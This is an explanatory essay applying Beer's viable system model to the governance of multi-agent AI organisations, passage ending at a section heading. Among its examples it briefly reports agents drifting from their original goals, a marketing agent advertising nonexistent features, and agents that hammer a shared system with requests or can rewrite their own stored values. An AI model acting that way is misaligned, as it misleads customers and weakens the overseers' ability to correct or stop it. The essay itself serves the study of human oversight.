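# Which functions a multi-agent AI organisation needs to stay governable over long horizons

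## What are an AI organisation and the viable system model?

An AI organisation is a lasting group of AI agents that divide their work, share records and have some way to assign and check tasks. Such groups can now work for weeks at a time, with some agents managing and others specialising, as people do in a company. Humans remain responsible for what the agents do, so they need ways to understand, correct, redirect and stop them.

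The viable system model is a theory of organisation that the English management scientist Stafford Beer developed over about thirty years from the early 1950s. It sets out the functions that any organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and he meant the theory to cover more than groups of people. In *The Viable System Model* (1989), he included computer-based communication networks among the systems it might describe.

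### Agents, orchestrators and organisations

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works in a loop. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into perceiving, reasoning, acting and revising. At each step, the model works from a running context, which is text containing its instructions, its earlier steps and the results so far. It picks an action, such as calling a tool, writing text or storing a note. The environment returns a result, which is added to the context before the next step. For example, a programming agent edits a file, runs the tests, finds that one has failed, and edits again, sometimes for thousands of steps.

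The loop can break while appearing to run. In what Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness, the agent receives the failed test and then repeats its old plan. Engineers guard against this with a harness, a program around the model that intercepts each tool call and returns the result in a form the model must address before continuing.

An orchestrator is an agent, or an ordinary program, that assigns work to other agents. To add refunds to a web shop, it might give the database change to one agent, the page design to another and the tests to a third, then collect the results. If the agents then shut down and leave nothing behind for the next job, they are only a group, and there is no organisation to govern. The same is true of five copies of a model that vote on an answer and then shut down.

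The difference is continuity. Later agents read earlier agents' records, the division of labour lasts beyond any one task, and the organisation has settled ways of assigning work and deciding whether to accept it. Every member can be replaced while these arrangements stay in place. Beer took the same view of human institutions, holding that what matters to the system is that an element does its job, whoever or whatever it is. He allowed for exceptions, having known businesses fail because they lost one man who brought in 85 per cent of sales.

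### What "governable" means over a long horizon

An organisation is governable if the people responsible for it can find out what it is doing and why, correct a part of it, change its purpose, and stop it entirely.

Staff can have some of these four abilities without the others. Suppose thirty agents maintain a retailer's web shop. The staff may be able to read every change the agents have made but unable to reverse one without breaking twenty others. They may easily replace a faulty pricing agent, yet find that the remaining agents keep pursuing sales volume after the board has decided to put profit first. Halting the orchestrator does not stop the whole organisation if the agents it has already started keep running, or if a scheduled job restarts the orchestrator at midnight. A full log of actions provides only half of the first ability, because it doesn't show whether a price was cut to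 clear old stock or by mistake.

A long horizon is any period long enough for tasks, agents, models and surroundings to change while the organisation continues, so it has no fixed length. A year after the imaginary shop opened, agents running on a newer model have replaced those that built the checkout, and the payment company has changed its rules, but the shop is still trading. These changes make each of the four abilities harder to keep.

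Finding out why something happened is harder because the reasons were in the context of an agent that no longer exists. Only what agents wrote down survives, and they have to write selectively because a context can hold only so much. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a short summary of a failed repair, including its cause and the attempted remedy, instead of the full error trace. That probably helps the next agent that has to fix something, but an investigator may want the details that the summary left out.

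A fault becomes harder to correct as it spreads beyond the agent that introduced it. Wang and colleagues propose that agents add solutions to a library of reusable skills, after testing each on at least two further cases, and that developers periodically retrain the underlying model on accumulated experience. Both would help an organisation learn, but once a bad procedure has entered the library or the model, removing the agent that invented it does not remove the procedure.

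Goal drift makes it harder to change an organisation's purpose. As results, error messages and sub-tasks pile up in the context, the original instruction has less and less influence on what the agent does. In programming, the agent shifts from meeting the specification towards making the current block of code run and the next test pass. Wang and colleagues propose two loops to correct this. The fast loop restates the original goal every 20 to 50 steps, along with what is done, what is pending and which requirements are failing. If the failures do not decline over several of these checks, a slower loop reconsiders the goal itself or calls in a person. The interval is design advice from a position paper. When people try to redirect an organisation, its agents may have drifted from the old purpose some time earlier, and older versions of that purpose may survive in notes and half-finished tasks.

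Finally, stopping the organisation gets harder as its commitments build up. Nobody can recall a sent email, and a deleted database may be gone for good. Customers and other programs come to depend on the service, and halting a database move halfway can do more damage than letting it finish. After a year, the responsible people need to know what is in progress before they can stop the organisation safely, and that is difficult to find out.

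### From an army unit to Chile

In *The Viable System Model*, Beer traces his model to his work as an army psychologist from 1947 to 1948. He ran an experimental unit of 180 young soldiers. All were illiterate, and a psychiatrist had graded them all as having psychopathological personalities. Twenty soldiers left and twenty arrived every fortnight, so the whole membership changed in about eighteen weeks. Visitors still found the unit extraordinary as an organic whole. Beer began to suspect that some regularities of behaviour hold for individuals, the groups they form and the institutions that contain those groups.

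Beer took the idea into the steel industry, where he worked as a production controller and in operational research, the application of scientific methods to management. He mapped a mathematical model of the brain on to a company that made steel rods, and published the basis of the approach in 1959 and 1960. Readers found the set theory difficult, so *Brain of the Firm* (1972) explained the model through the human nervous system. Some critics then dismissed the model as an analogy, and Beer rebuilt it from first principles in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979).

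To answer the charge that he was relying on analogy, Beer proposed reducing two systems to formal descriptions that deliberately drop detail, then checking whether the descriptions match. Factory accountants do something similar when they cost production as if all three shifts behaved alike, which hides the differences between shifts but keeps the figures manageable. Beer admitted that this method can't prove a model and that one can only try the model on further systems to see whether it fails.

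The largest trial was in Chile. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a senior manager at the state agency that was nationalising industry for President Salvador Allende, wrote to ask Beer for help. In five chapters added to the second edition of *Brain of the Firm*, Beer recounts that he arrived in Santiago on 4 November and had agreed a plan with Flores's team by the 12th. He estimated that rich countries saw their economic figures perhaps nine months late, and the plan was for Chile to see its figures daily, using equipment that was already out of date. Under Project Cybersyn, factories would send a few vital measures by telex to computers in Santiago, programs would check them for significant changes, and any warning would go back to the managers of the plant concerned. The telex network was in place within the planned four months. Allende's overthrow in 1973 ended the project.

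Beer's question was always how systems are viable, by which he meant "capable of independent existence". *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies* (Pérez Ríos, 2025) describes viability as the capacity to maintain an organisation's existence through time, whatever changes occur around it. Beer's model thus explains survival, which is not the same as being steerable, since an organisation could adapt very well while ignoring the people responsible for it.

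### The five functions

Beer numbered his functions and called them systems. In plain terms they are these:

- Operations (System 1): the units that do the organisation's actual work. In a large corporation these are its divisions.
- Coordination (System 2): the shared schedules, rules and records that keep operating units from disturbing one another.
- Control (System 3): the function that allocates resources and manages the operating units as a whole, here and now. It may sacrifice one division's needs to those of the others, or even close a division down.
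- Anticipation (System 4): the function Beer called intelligence, which watches the outside world and the future and proposes changes. It has to work from some model of the organisation itself, or it could not tell which outside events matter.
- Policy (System 5): the function that keeps purpose and identity and settles conflicts between present operations and future needs.

Beer uses an example from manufacturing to show why coordination is separate from control, even though control might seem to include it. One division supplies a material to four others, and its output falls. The supplier's managers are too proud or too hopeful to mention it, or they mention "a bit of trouble" that nobody can interpret. The customers start hoarding stock, the finance department objects to the cost, and soon everyone is withholding information and guessing what the others will do. The divisions needed the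 new output figure, sent to all of them at once in a form each could use, rather than an order from above.

Control also has an audit channel, which Beer called System 3*. Audit checks operations directly instead of relying on the operating units' own reports. Routine reports include only what their format allows, so truly new information tends to be left out. In the appendix to *Diagnosing the System* (1985), Beer describes audit as sporadic and "high-variety", meaning that it happens occasionally and examines real work in detail. He warns there that coordination and audit are the parts of his model people misread most often. Coordination deals only with oscillation, the kind of mutual disturbance that the hoarding divisions produced.

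The model also has an alarm channel, which carries urgent signals past the normal hierarchy to those responsible for policy. Beer called it "algedonic", from the Greek for pain and pleasure. An alarm does not have to identify the cause of a problem. The glossary of *Brain of the Firm* gives the example of a fail-safe device that shuts down a whole plant when some critical measure goes too high. Beer thought that most organisations had such a channel but set its threshold far too high, so that the alarm reached the top when the emergency was nearly over.

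One person or agent can perform several of these functions, and several can share one. Beer told readers that the boxes in his model were not boxes on an organisation chart, and that senior managers all take part in Systems 3, 4 and 5. For example, a divisional chief who also sits on the main board helps to make policy and then receives it as an instruction. Similarly, in an AI organisation, one orchestrator may perform both coordination and control, while a test program, a second agent and a human reviewer share the audit.

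Beer argued that sharing a function is harmless as long as the contributions add up to the whole function. In his experience, the usual problem was that they did not, because everyone assumed that someone else was doing a necessary job. The result is an oversight gap, a kind of event or change that no component or person is responsible for noticing or acting on. An organisation chart will not reveal the gap, because every position on the chart may be filled by someone who is working hard.

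Beer was less committed to the number five than his diagrams suggest. He claimed that the five functions were jointly necessary and sufficient for viability, which needs its own evidence, but he also called the number arbitrary and said that dividing the functions differently might have produced another count. He insisted on keeping policy, which is System 5, because only that function closes the system and gives it an identity. Yet he found it very difficult to say who or what System 5 is in a given case. In Chile, he thought it was the president, until President Allende told him it was the people.

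### Recursion

Beer's central principle is recursion, which means that every viable system contains viable systems and is contained in one. His instructions for drawing the model use a corporation with six divisions, each with six companies. The corporation gets one chart, which shows the divisions as closed boxes. Each division then gets its own chart with all five functions, and so does each company, which makes 36 charts at the third level. An analyst who does not need them all can draw only a typical or difficult division.

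It helps to choose one level of the organisation and keep to it, which Beer found harder than people imagine. The retailer's thirty agents form one system, a team of five among them may form a smaller one, and the retailer itself, with its human managers, contains both. The question "Who sets policy?" has a different answer at each level. A team may watch closely for changes in its own programming tools while nobody at the level of the thirty watches for changes in consumer law. Beer observed that managers tend to regard the levels above and below as utterly unlike their own, although the same functions have to exist at each.

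The principle fits single agents less neatly. An agent that exists for ten minutes to rewrite one file is hardly capable of independent existence, so the smallest unit worth charting separately may be a lasting team.

### Variety and Ashby's law

Beer measured complexity by variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can take. A lamp that is on or off has a variety of two. Each additional lamp doubles the variety, so five lamps have 32 states. Because of this doubling, it is convenient to count variety in bits, or yes-or-no distinctions, so five lamps have a variety of five bits. If each of the retailer's thirty agents is either on course or off course, together they have 2³⁰ states, a little over a billion.

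An organisation has even more ways of matching responses to states than it has states. Beer considers a box with two on-off inputs and two on-off outputs. Its four input patterns can be matched to its four output patterns in 4⁴, or 256, ways. He calculated that for a firm with 300 inputs and 300 outputs, a computer the size of the earth would need the age of the earth to work through the possibilities. Managers therefore can't find the best arrangement by checking every one. Organisations function by discarding most of the information, and managers need skill to choose what to discard.

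The limit on how much a regulator can afford to lose comes from the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose introduction to cybernetics (Ashby, 1956) became a landmark of the field. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to absorb. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on the subject, gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

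where D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses, E for the outcomes that remain, and K for any buffering that absorbs disturbances passively. With variety in bits, subtraction here amounts to dividing the numbers of states.

Suppose that eight kinds of fault can occur in the web shop, and that no single response brings two different faults to the same result. For example, restarting the server fixes a frozen program but not a wrong price list. A repair agent with only two responses can then restore normal service after at most two of the eight faults. Whatever it chooses, at least four different outcomes remain, because three bits of disturbance minus one bit of response leaves two bits, or four states. Eight well-chosen responses could bring all eight faults to the same good outcome. A buffer, such as a queue that evens out bursts of traffic, also helps. If it absorbs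 half the faults before they reach the agent, K is one bit, and the minimum falls from four outcomes to two.

A regulator needs to tell situations apart as well as have responses to them. An agent with eight remedies and a single warning light marked "fault" has no basis for choosing which remedy to use. In Wang and colleagues' version of the law, an agent is limited by the variety it can represent or the variety of what it can do, whichever is smaller. Beer made the converse point to Ashby, who was a psychiatrist. He said psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so the fine distinctions in naming did not help them manage the illness.

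When the regulator's variety does not match that of the system it regulates, Beer saw two remedies, which an organisation can combine. It can reduce the variety that reaches the regulator by filtering, grouping and summarising, or increase the variety of the regulator's responses by delegating or adding tools. How far either remedy can help a few people in charge of thousands of agents needs a separate calculation.

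*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a limited tautology, argues that those who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary cases, and warns that it may lead designers to miss good options. Beer defended the law against the charge of tautology by saying that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong, and by asking why managers constantly act as if the law were false if it is so obvious. His defence answers that charge better than it answers the warning about design. The arithmetic in the web shop example assumed that no single response settles two different faults, which is false in some situations.

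An off switch produces the same result whatever the fault, known or unknown, so one response is enough. Someone still has to recognise when to use it, but that is a single yes-or-no judgement. Ashby's law therefore constrains the power to stop an AI organisation much less than the power to correct or redirect one that has to keep running, because different faults then need different responses.

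## Which parts of a multi-agent system perform each function?

A hypothetical bank has handed its customer support to 1,000 AI agents. Each agent can settle about 20 cases a day, so together they can settle about 20,000. The cases are disputed card payments, lost cards, transfers that never arrived and loan instalments that customers can't pay. The agents work in 40 teams of 25, each team specialises in one kind of case, and an orchestrator assigns the work. A few bank employees are accountable for all of the agents' work. The example's numbers help to check whether an arrangement that works for three agents would also work for a thousand.

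For each of Beer's functions, the table names a component that could perform it and the evidence that would show it does. Evidence is needed because the description above and the agents' titles don't show which components perform these functions. An agent called "head of strategy", for example, may have no effect on what the system does.

| Function | What it decides at the bank | Over what period | Component that could perform it | What would show that it really does |
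|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | How to settle each case | Minutes to days | Case agents with access to account tools | Account records match the outcomes that the agents report |
| Coordination | Who may change a customer's record now, and which version of a procedure applies | Seconds to hours | Locks, queues, version control, notification rules | No two agents refund the same payment, and every team affected by a new procedure has it before the next case |
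| Control | How many agents and how much money each kind of case gets | Hours to weeks | An orchestrator with a budget and the power to move or halt agents | Agents change teams when the load changes, and spending stops at the limit |
| Audit | Whether the work matches the reports | Irregular intervals | A checker that reads accounts and messages directly | It finds faults missing from the teams' reports, including faults that staff planted as a test |
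| Anticipation | Which outside changes should alter the organisation | Weeks to years | An agent or person with a standing task to watch law, fraud and customers | Dated proposals that came before the trouble did, each with an answer |
| Policy | What the organisation is for, and which aim wins when two conflict | Months to years, or at once in a conflict | Named executives, with written values that agents can read but not change | A decision that went against a current target, followed by a change in what agents do |
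| Alarm channel | Only whether a signal is serious enough to pass on | Minutes | A direct call to a named person | Drills that time the gap between a fault and that person's response |

Several of these components are not agents. For example, a lock on a customer's record is a few lines of ordinary code, and it prevents double refunds without any agent having to remember a rule.

The last column follows Beer's dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does. Tim Kellogg's *Viable Systems* applies this to AI agents. An agent's stored instructions may describe it as honest, but people have to read its logs to find out whether it is.

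### Mappings from working systems

Engineers applied Beer's model to machines before language-model agents existed in their present form. *A Design of the ViaBots Model for Industrial Assembly Line Application* (Pudane, Ardavs and colleagues, 2020) used it to organise a group of different robots on an assembly line. Kellogg, by contrast, built two agents first and sorted their parts by function after learning of the model.

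Of these two agents, Strix researches how language models fall into repetitive behaviour, and Lumen writes software. Both keep their memory in Git, a version-control program that records every change to a set of files and can merge copies that have diverged. Kellogg counts Git as coordination because Lumen has run on two or more computers at once, each with its own copy of the memory. Control covers money and attention. A subscription caps what Strix can spend, scheduled jobs wake it every two hours, and each agent keeps a list of its top three priorities. For anticipation, Kellogg suggests a scheduled scan of a customer database that might detect a customer becoming less friendly. Policy is a written set of values.

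Kellogg reports that Lumen was very active before it had those values but became useful and autonomous only afterwards, though this is one builder's impression of one agent. Kellogg's policy setup matters more here because it lets agents rewrite the memory that holds their own values. That makes them less governable, so the table puts the bank's values where agents can read them but not change them.

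Kellogg's version of the alarm channel also differs from what a bank would need, which is a way to carry bad news to a person. Strix records "wins", such as an experiment that went well, and a program puts the last seven days of them back into its memory. This signal goes straight from operations to policy, as Beer wanted, but it carries good news to the agent. According to *VSM*, Strix's notes on Beer's model, pain signals travel faster than pleasure signals because they call for immediate correction. Kellogg admits to having struggled with this part of the design.

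Philipp Enderle's *Your AI Agents Need an Org Chart* started from a failure. Enderle, who runs a small healthcare software business, had set three agents to work together, one on code, one on servers and one on marketing. Within a week, the marketing agent had advertised two features that did not exist, and the server agent had sent a 2 a.m. alert about a change the coding agent had made on purpose.

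Enderle's redesign uses rules instead of an agent for coordination. For example, when marketing mentions a feature on the website, product development has to confirm that the feature exists. Control splits resources between the three areas at 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Audit checks the last five code changes to see whether the tests really passed. The policy entry lists decisions that need a human, including pricing and anything that touches patient data.

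Rules between particular agents work when there are only three agents. Enderle's later article, *Your Multi-Agent Framework Handles Operations. What About the Other Five?*, gives the number of possible one-way channels among n agents as n(n − 1), which is 6 for three agents and 20 for five. The bank's 1,000 agents would have 999,000 possible channels, so the bank would have to attach its rules to things the agents share, such as customer records and procedures.

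*From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a system that copies the structure of a company instead of using Beer's model. A single human is chief executive. Agents serve as human resources manager, executive assistant, chief operating officer and chief sales officer, and they recruit specialists from a market of ready-made agents.

A supervising agent splits a project into tasks and assigns them, and no result passes to the next task until a supervisor has accepted it. By default, a task goes up to the next level of the hierarchy after three rounds of review and fails if it runs for more than an hour, and the project pauses once it has spent its budget. The human resources agent reviews each participant every three projects. An agent that fails three reviews in a row goes on an improvement plan, and is removed if it fails again.

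Most of this is control, and it is unusually thorough. The other functions are less present than the job titles suggest. The supervisor who reviews a task is usually the one who assigned it, so the review is a routine management check rather than an independent audit. The organisation learns by turning lessons from finished projects into standing procedures, but those lessons come from inside the organisation. Yu and colleagues describe market signals and strategic priorities as unavailable to the system, and rely on the human for them. The human is therefore responsible for both anticipation and policy, and also decides when to stop.

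On PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects, OneManCompany succeeded 84.67 per cent of the time, against 69.19 per cent for the best earlier system, at a cost of about $6.91 a project. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because OneManCompany ran on a newer Claude model than the earlier system, and Yu and colleagues have not measured what each part contributes. The benchmark also scores finished work, which is the output of operations, Beer's System 1. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which applies Beer's model to agents in general, distinguishes a highly capable System 1 from a viable whole.

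### Is a work queue coordination or control?

Lumen can add jobs to its own queue. Kellogg classifies the queue as coordination because it keeps jobs from getting entangled with each other, but adds that it could also count as control, since Lumen uses it to allocate its own resources.

Other writers define coordination differently from Beer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a coordination layer that includes message routes and timing. The layer also includes who has authority to decide, when work ends, and what happens if an agent fails or agents keep disagreeing, most of which Beer would assign to control. In *The Incomplete Agent*, an essay on AI products, coordination means exposing contradictions. If one model estimates the chance of a recession at 35 per cent and another at 60, the system should report the gap and explain it.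 That is useful, but a lasting difference between estimates is not the oscillation that Beer assigned to System 2.

Beer held that the model has no "correct" interpretation, only more and less useful ones, though he thought some readings could destroy its power to explain viability. It seems most useful to classify the decision rather than the software. At the bank, a queue performs coordination when it hands out cases in order of arrival and lets only one agent hold each case. If a payment failure brings in 6,000 extra cases in an afternoon, that is a full day's work for 300 agents handling 20 cases a day each, and someone has to decide which other customers will wait. That decision belongs to control, even if the orchestrator carries it out by changing a priority setting in the same queue.

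OneManCompany separates the two kinds of decision. Each agent works on one task at a time, taking the first that is ready, while a supervisor decides who gets which task and a budget limits the total. If a bank assumed that having a queue covered both functions, it could find during the payment failure that nobody had the authority to make loan customers wait.

### Is reading the news anticipation?

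In Beer's drawing of the model, an organisation meets its environment through its operating units as well as through System 4, so a tool that imports outside data isn't necessarily part of System 4. For example, a bank agent that looks up a shop's refund terms to settle a case is doing operational work. Beer labelled anticipation, the function of System 4, "outside and future", and the refund terms are outside the bank but not about the future. Kellogg writes that any tool that imports outside data is "technically" System 4, and then that the spirit of System 4 is adaptability.

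Reading the news counts as anticipation when no current case calls for it and the findings can change the organisation. Enderle's first configuration meets the first condition by listing competitors, new language models and changes in privacy law as subjects to watch. Its audit entry includes a schedule and an instruction to tell a human about any failure, but the watch list has neither. Enderle's later article adds a channel that carries outside findings into operational planning.

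*The Incomplete Agent* counts two other things as anticipation. One is the index of a customer's code that Devin, a programming agent, keeps between sessions. Such an index helps an agent know what it is working on, which is necessary for anticipation, but it won't reveal a new competitor. The other is a rule for discounting old analysis, under which breaking news loses half its influence in six hours, a weekly analysis in three days and a long-term thesis in fourteen. The bank could use such a rule to keep last year's fraud forecast from influencing this year's staffing.

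Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, offers a sharper dividing line. The theory treats an agent as having a model that predicts what it will observe. The agent then learns or acts so as to shrink the gap between prediction and observation. To translate Beer's functions into these terms, give each operating team i its own measure of the gap, Fᵢ, and let Dᵢⱼ measure how far teams i and j disagree about facts that concern them both. Operations and coordination together then minimise

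Σ Fᵢ + λ Σ Dᵢⱼ

where λ sets how much agreement counts. Control sets the teams' targets from summaries of their work. Policy fixes which outcomes the organisation prefers. Anticipation compares whole models of the outside world and selects the one that best explains what has happened there so far.

If the bank's card team expected 700 disputes tomorrow but now expects 900 after a busy shopping weekend, it has updated a number within its existing model. Now suppose customers have started using their own AI assistants, which automatically file disputes over tiny sums. Adjusting the old forecast won't capture this change, because the old model doesn't include such customers. Somebody has to propose a different model, and probably a different way of handling disputes. Most news-reading tools only update numbers within an existing model.

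The translation has weak points. The formula does not include time, so it cannot represent two teams overreacting to each other's late reports, which is the problem Beer's coordination is meant to solve. It also takes preferences as given, regardless of who set them, so it cannot distinguish a purpose the board chose from one the agents drifted into. The people responsible for the bank need to know which it is.

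### What three surveys found missing

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to identify what current practice leaves out. It divides the governance of agents into four layers by scale: the single agent, the collective of interacting agents, the team of people and agents, and the automated fleet.

These layers do not correspond to Beer's functions. Control in Beer's sense appears in at least three of them, as a spending cap on one agent, separate budgets for groups of agents, and a fleet-wide allowance for errors. The layer for people and agents contains the alarm channel and an inequality that compares human oversight capacity with the variety of agents' behaviour. Telukunta and colleagues list 36 mechanisms across the four layers, and none is meant to detect changes in law, competitors or customers' habits. Their surveys therefore did not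 cover anticipation and can't show whether it is missing.

The surveys cover documented failures, tools on the market and public descriptions of deployments.

| Layer | Failures that involve it (of 62) | Tools that describe a mechanism in detail (of 22) | Tools that describe or claim one (of 22) | Mean score of 35 deployments (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53 | 11 | 19 | 0.25 |
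| Collective | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0.00 |
| People and agents | 43 | 8 | 18 | 0.23 |
| Fleet | 49 | 9 | 20 | 0.24 |

For the survey of failures, Telukunta and colleagues screened 363 candidates from incident databases, company post-mortems and researchers' disclosures. A Claude model extracted each candidate's features twice, using differently worded prompts, and fixed rules assigned layers based on those features. A GPT model then repeated the work. Agreement between the two models was 0.643 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The first author settled the differences.

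Telukunta and colleagues assigned each of 62 failures to one main layer and recorded any other layers involved as secondary. The single agent was the main layer in 52 failures, although they had predicted a material share for the collective and for teams of people and agents. Much of this result comes from their rule, which assigns a failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. A case in which both a guardrail and a human reviewer failed therefore counts as a single-agent failure. For this reason, they base their argument on the secondary layers. Fifty-one failures had at least one, and 36 of the 52 single-agent failures also involved human oversight.

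The coding is also least reliable for the secondary layers. For each failure, Telukunta and colleagues compared the secondary layers assigned by the two companies' models. On average, both had named only about 17 per cent of the layers that either had named. Agent failures probably do often have several causes, as industrial accidents do, but the exact proportions deserve little trust. Public databases also over-represent spectacular incidents compared with slow, silent ones.

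Telukunta and colleagues surveyed the documentation of monitoring platforms, orchestration software, and guardrail programs, which filter what an agent may do. A tool earned full marks for a layer if its documentation described just one relevant mechanism in operational detail, but no tool met even this low standard for the collective layer. The mechanisms they looked for in that layer include a register of which agents depend on which, and alerts when an error spreads from one agent to others.

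An invented incident at a bank illustrates the danger. An agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen account and writes its conclusion to a shared store. Other agents read it and start locking accounts. The human staff receive thousands of separate, plausible tickets, while the dashboards show every agent as healthy. The bank could buy a good guardrail program and a good monitoring platform and still be vulnerable to this kind of failure.

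For the third survey, Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 deployments from case studies, engineering blogs, talks and job advertisements, counting any lack of evidence as a lack of capability. Twenty-eight received identical scores of 0.25 for three layers and zero for the collective layer. The overall index is 0.6 times the weakest layer's score plus 0.4 times the average, so each of these deployments scored 0.4 × 0.1875, or 0.075. All 35 fell below 0.25, where the first level of maturity starts, mostly because of the shared zero. Telukunta and colleagues had expected human oversight to be the weakest layer.

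A published case study is unlikely to describe how a company monitors its agents' interactions, so a score of zero may be too low. Telukunta and colleagues also accept that few companies yet run large groups of agents. Companies without such groups would have little to monitor, and vendors would have few customers for a monitoring tool. The empty rows for tools and deployments may therefore have the same cause. Together, the surveys make it plausible that few organisations monitor how their agents affect one another, but they don't establish how much harm this has done.

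### Do agent frameworks supply only operations?

Enderle argues that popular frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build groups of agents, supply operations and leave almost everything else to the developer. Of the four Enderle scored, CrewAI and LangGraph got partial credit for control, AutoGen got partial credit for coordination, and the OpenAI Agents SDK got credit only for operations. None got any credit for audit, anticipation or policy. Beer had endorsed a similar observation, that human managers readily see the need for operations, control and policy but often miss coordination and anticipation.

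CrewAI's documentation shows that the claim understates the role of control. *Hierarchical Process* describes a mode that imitates a traditional organisational hierarchy. In its example, a "Project Manager" agent assigns tasks according to what the other agents can do. CrewAI's *FAQs* make the manager responsible for planning, delegation and validation, which are all control's jobs. The validation is not an audit in Beer's sense, because the manager is checking work that it delegated.

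The survey of tools provides a partial check for the other three frameworks. Telukunta and colleagues found that the documentation of all four described a mechanism for keeping a single agent within bounds and one from the layer for people and agents, which includes approval gates and override switches. The frameworks therefore supply much more than operations, including ways for a person to step in. None of the four had a mechanism for the collective, so Enderle's low marks for coordination seem more accurate, although the two categories only partly overlap.

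The survey has no category for anticipation, so it doesn't test that part of Enderle's claim. Policy is a special case because no vendor could supply a bank's purpose, but a framework can offer a place to record it and a rule about who may change it. Developers can add a purpose or a scheduled news scan to an agent in any framework, but someone at the bank has to notice that these are needed.

Enderle also has an interest in the answer, because the same scorecard gives full marks on every function to ViableOS, a tool Enderle is building. When the article appeared, ViableOS generated configuration files but had no engine to run them, so nothing yet enforced the deadlines and escalations they specified.

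## What keeps cooperating agents from getting in each other's way?

Beer's model gives operating units considerable freedom. In *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies*, Pérez Ríos recommends making each decision as close as possible to where it is needed, and limiting a unit's freedom only as far as the cohesion of the whole requires. At the bank, the agents in a card team therefore decide for themselves how to settle a disputed payment. But forty teams deciding independently will sometimes disturb one another, even if every decision is sensible. Coordination, which is System 2 in Beer's model, has to dampen these disturbances without telling the teams how to do their work.

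### Two teams and one backlog

Suppose the bank wants about 500 disputed payments in the queue, enough to keep its agents busy, and 600 are waiting, a gap of 100. Two teams that can take on extra work check the queue every hour. Each sees the gap and brings in enough agents to clear 100 more cases than usual. Together they clear 200 extra, so the queue drops to 400 and the gap becomes −100. An hour later, both teams see the shortfall, and each clears 100 fewer cases than usual. The queue returns to 600, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

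With three teams, the swings grow. The gap goes from 100 to −200 and then to 400, so the queue falls to 300 and rises to 900. The next correction would remove 1,200 cases, and it stops only because the queue runs empty. In general, if n teams each correct a fraction k of the gap g, the next gap is

g′ = (1 − nk)g

If two teams each correct the whole gap, they multiply it by −1 every hour. Three teams multiply it by −2, and all forty of the bank's teams would multiply it by −39. If each team instead corrects an equal share, so that k = 1/n, the gap closes in one step. Two teams would take 50 cases each, and both could still choose which cases to take and how to settle them.

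This rule depends on an accurate count of the teams. Suppose two teams are instructed to "correct half the gap", and the bank later adds two more with the same instructions. Now nk is 2, and the endless cycle returns. Over a long horizon, it is safer for teams to look up n in a current list of the teams.

Outdated figures cause similar trouble. If the teams divide the gap correctly but work from a count that is an hour old, the gap goes from 100 to 100, 0, −100, −100, 0 and then back to 100. Halving every correction makes these swings die away, but the teams then respond more slowly.

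### Locks, queues, schedules and records

A lock would let one team claim the whole gap while the other left it alone. An agent that crashes while holding a lock can block the others, so locks usually expire after a set time. Two agents can also block each other if each has locked a record that the other is waiting for. Programmers prevent this by making every agent take its locks in the same order.

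A queue replaces the shared figure with separate cases and gives each case to one agent, but it still needs a rule about how often agents may ask for work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

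Under a schedule, the teams check at different times. If one team corrects the gap on the hour and the second checks at half past, the second will find nothing left to do, as long as the correction shows up within thirty minutes.

With a shared record, one team writes that it is taking 60 cases and the other subtracts 60 from the gap, but this works only if agents read the record before they act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with groups of 4 to 16 simulated users, each with a personal assistant agent. The agents in each group had to agree on a single meal order or booking, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 per cent of completed orders, but it had entered that agent's context in time in only 47 to 67 per cent.

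Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failures with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of these reruns, compared with 45.5 per cent of unchanged reruns.

A record also has to mean the same thing to everyone who reads it. If a team writes "60 cases resolved", other teams may not know whether the customers have their money or the agents have only made a decision. A message format with separate fields for cases decided and cases paid would remove the doubt. But language models write free text, so software usually checks the format afterwards and has the model try again if it is wrong. A format check won't catch gradual changes in meaning, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out can happen over many exchanges without an obvious error in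 any single message.

### Splitting the work

Dividing work is harder for agents than for people in one respect, because copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a shared programming project at the same moment, 18 of them gave the same name to the branch (a separate line of changes to the code) they created.

Giving each agent a different number can help agents spread out their choices. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents read the same record and chose where to send their requests. A perfect group would have completed eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 without numbers, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The total number of requests sent to the more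 popular option was almost the same with shared and different numbers, so the improvement came from how the choices were spread within each group. Groups running on Gemini improved in a similar way, but agents running on Haiku all chose the same option whichever numbers they saw.

The division of work among agents also has to follow the structure of the task, which can change partway through. AI Engineer's *multi agent systems* describes a February 2026 project in which Nicholas Carlini had parallel agents build a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. While many unrelated tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. When the task became compiling Linux, the agents ended up working on the same bottleneck, duplicating effort and making conflicting changes. The team then used an existing compiler for most of the files and the new one for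 a few, which presumably gave the agents separate faults to work on again.

### What coordination costs

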